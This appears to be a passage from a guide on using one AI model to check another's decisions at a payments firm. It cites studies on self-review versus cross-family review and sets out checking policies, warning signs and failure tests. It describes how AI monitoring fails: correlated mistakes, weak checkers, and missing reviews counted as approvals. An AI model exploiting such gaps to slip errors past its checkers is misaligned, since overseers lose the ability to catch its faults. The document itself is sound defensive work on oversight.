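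In the study, checking gave the largest gains when a model checked answers from another family and the smallest when it checked its own. When the checker came from another family, the gain fell as the two models' answers became more alike. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Checking their own work may have helped these models so little partly because they already do it while solving a problem. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models did so in 96% and 73% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for older models.

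Checkers also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions, which take about as much knowledge to check as to answer. Comparing an invoice with an order is probably more like a puzzle, and judging whether an unfamiliar supplier is genuine is probably more like a factual question. The largest of these models had 72 billion parameters, and all are now old.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) tested how a reviewer's ability affects the result. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems, different models reviewed the same answers, and Flash-Lite revised each rejected answer once.

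| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 |
| The same model | 85% | 35% | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b, from another family | 56% | 2% | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, much weaker | 4% | 0% | 52 |

The same model caught the most mistakes only because it rejected so much. At these rates it would send about 340 correct payments a month to the firm's staff, while the reviewer from another family would send about 20. The weakest reviewer changed nothing and doubled token use. Only the improvement from 52 to 64 is clearly larger than chance would explain, so the study doesn't establish that the other family's reviewer led to better final answers than self-review.

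Song's main experiment also leaves unclear whether family or skill is responsible. It used 150 errors planted in 30 Korean-language programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found about 52%, and the mixed pair's lead over them could be due to chance. Reviews by the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash were no better than Claude's own.

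Claude did best on the programs and the outside reviewers did best on the tutorials, so the better checker may depend on the type of document. Software judged which errors each review had found, and Song couldn't verify the records of Claude's reviews, so the percentages are approximate. Even the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors.

A checker's uncertainty may also predict errors better when the checker is more capable than the model it checks, though the evidence is mixed. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compares two ways of predicting which answers are wrong: the answering model's own uncertainty and the uncertainty of a second model that reads the answer. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On answers from OLMo-7B, the uncertainty of three more accurate models scored 0.81 to 0.88, compared with 0.77 for OLMo-7B's own. But on answers from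 Gemma-270M, Llama-3-8B's uncertainty scored 0.70 and Gemma-270M's own scored 0.71, even though this pair had the widest gap in accuracy. When the two models were about equally accurate, the second model's uncertainty usually predicted errors less well than the answering model's own.

These results are a problem for a firm whose best model makes the decisions, because every available checker is weaker. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, a second model disagreed with the more accurate model on only about 40% of its errors on average, less than the half in the payments example. If staff settle every dispute correctly, having B decide and A check would let the same errors through.

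Companies already sell this kind of check. In April 2026, GitHub added a reviewer called Rubber Duck to its Copilot coding assistant. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the work and GPT-5.4 reviewed it, the pair closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Opus 4.6 on a test of difficult coding problems. GitHub gave no result for Sonnet reviewed by another Claude model, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from using a different model family and how much from having a second review at all. In May, GitHub also added a Claude model to review GPT's work (GitHub, 2026).

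Copilot calls the reviewer only at certain points, such as after drafting a plan, after writing complicated code, and when the agent gets stuck. The payments firm could save money in the same way by having B check only payments above a certain size. But if B checked too few, the firm would have to learn of a fault in A from a rise in disputes, which would take much longer.

### Choosing a policy for each task

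A firm can choose its policy by working through these steps for each type of task:

1. **Reversibility.** If staff can undo a failure quickly and cheaply, use the model with the lowest total of price and expected loss, and check a sample of its work.
2. **Shape of the loss.** Estimate how many failures in one month would do far more harm than the same failures spread over a year. If no realistic number would, give the work to the strongest model and add a checker only if it saves more than it costs. If a fault in that model could exceed the number, continue.
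3. **Skill gap.** Test a possible checker on past cases. The number of disputes is at least the difference between the two models' error counts, so if A makes 20 errors and B makes 200, staff will have at least 180 disputes. If they can't handle that many, find a better checker. If no staff are available, limit each model's share so that the firm can survive a fault in any one of them.
4. **Error correlation.** Count how many of A's known mistakes the checker repeats. If it repeats most of them, use a different kind of check, such as a phone call or a comparison with bank records.
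5. **Single disasters.** If one failure would be irreversible and ruinous, require several models to agree and a person to approve. Set the permission limits outside the models.

Some tasks should stay with people. Tomašev and colleagues point out that close monitoring adds to the cost of using AI for high-consequence work and can make a human the cheaper choice. They also ask how many agents one person can oversee without tiring and making mistakes. The firm should therefore set a maximum number of disputes per employee before it chooses a checker.

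For the payments firm, the result might look like this:

| Task | Who decides | Check | If A is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a supplier's question | A cheap model | Staff read one answer in 50 | No change |
| Release an ordinary payment | A | B decides separately, and staff settle disputes | B decides and C checks |
| Release a payment above $100,000 | A, B and C must agree | A manager approves | The payment waits, or the manager decides |
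| Change a supplier's bank details | A member of staff | A phone call to a number already on file | No change |

The firm should also write into the policy who can change it, how many disputes in a day will stop A, and what happens if a checker doesn't answer. Reid and colleagues recommend staged testing that gradually increases exposure to harm. The firm could run B silently for a month while staff keep making the decisions, then use the new policy for small payments and later for large ones.

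### Signs that a policy is failing

Disputes can fall because the two models have started to make the same mistakes. Suppose A and B continue to make 20 and 30 errors a month, but B starts to repeat all of A's mistakes. Disputes fall from 30 to 10, and unnoticed errors rise from 10 to 20. This could happen if B's developer releases a version that resembles A, or if someone changes the software so that B can see A's answer. Disputes would also fall if both models had improved, so the firm has to find out why they fell.

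*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes disagreement as strong evidence that something needs attention, and agreement as only weak evidence that an answer is correct. In one of its projects, the researchers had already accepted an incorrect translation, and they found the error only because a second model, which they were trying for cost reasons, disagreed.

Staff should therefore also audit some of the payments on which the models agree. Shared mistakes may follow a pattern. When all nine judges in Kohli's main test were wrong, about half of their mistakes were false reports of a contradiction. If the payments firm found that most shared errors involved credit notes, it could send payments with credit notes to staff. Gorbett and colleagues also predicted shared errors from the internal activity of open-weight models. Among the 10% of agreed statements that looked most suspicious, 31% to 48%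 were false, compared with 5% to 18% of statements chosen at random. The method worked less well on unfamiliar types of question.

The firm should also watch how often staff side with A. The expected rate is about two-thirds. If it rises to 95%, either B has become much worse or staff have stopped checking.

A model's share of the stakes can grow without anyone deciding to increase it. Suppose a firm limits A to 40% of its payments, but staff send each urgent exception to A until it handles 55%. A fault would then cause about 165 errors on A's payments alone, enough to ruin the firm. Under the checker policy, A decides everything, so a more useful figure is the share of stakes decided and checked by models from the same family. That share could rise if someone replaced B with a cheaper model from A's developer.

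A fallback is suspect if nobody can say when it last handled real work. Its instructions may be out of date, its credentials may have expired, or its supplier may have replaced the model.

### Tests that expose these failures

The firm can plant errors to test the whole process. It could mix five false invoices a month in with the real ones and set the payment system to block them whatever the outcome. For each false invoice, the firm records whether A caught it, whether B caught it, and whether staff settled any dispute correctly. To test whether staff defer to A, the firm should include some invoices that A is known to get wrong and B is known to get right. Ten of these are enough to distinguish staff who catch 90% from staff who catch 14%, but not from staff who catch 80%.

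The planted errors should come from real mistakes and frauds where possible. According to Song's run logs, Claude invented the errors in that experiment. A model may not think of the kinds of mistake it fails to notice, so a firm that had A invent the tests could overestimate how well the process works.

Switching off A for an hour on an ordinary day shows whether B and C take over, whether B gets its credentials, and whether staff receive the large payments. The firm should switch off B too, because a missing review can easily count as approval. In Tanveer's first run, a usage limit cut short 29% of the middle reviewer's reviews, and the program recorded the empty answers as acceptances. Song found 14 failed reviews that the software had scored as finding no errors.

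If the firm's system did the same with 29% of payments during a fault in A, about 87 errors would pass without any review. Up to 21 more would pass because B shared them, making up to 108 in total. If about 45% of reviews were missing, the total could reach the firm's limit of 150. The system should treat every missing review as a dispute.

The firm must measure error rates and correlations again whenever a model gets a new version. An upgrade could reduce A's errors from 20 to 12 a month but leave the 10 that B shares. As the checker, B would then catch two errors a month instead of 10, and the firm might do better with C as the checker. *Beyond Leaderboards* recommends storing every model's result on every case. The firm then needs to run only the new version to compare it with all the other models.

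The firm should also repeat the measurement when it changes the instructions. Reid and colleagues note that models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt's wording. If staff add a sentence about foreign invoices to the instructions for A and B, it could cause both to make the same mistake. The firm should test the new wording on past invoices and, if possible, introduce it for one model a week before the other, so that any mistake it causes shows up as disputes.
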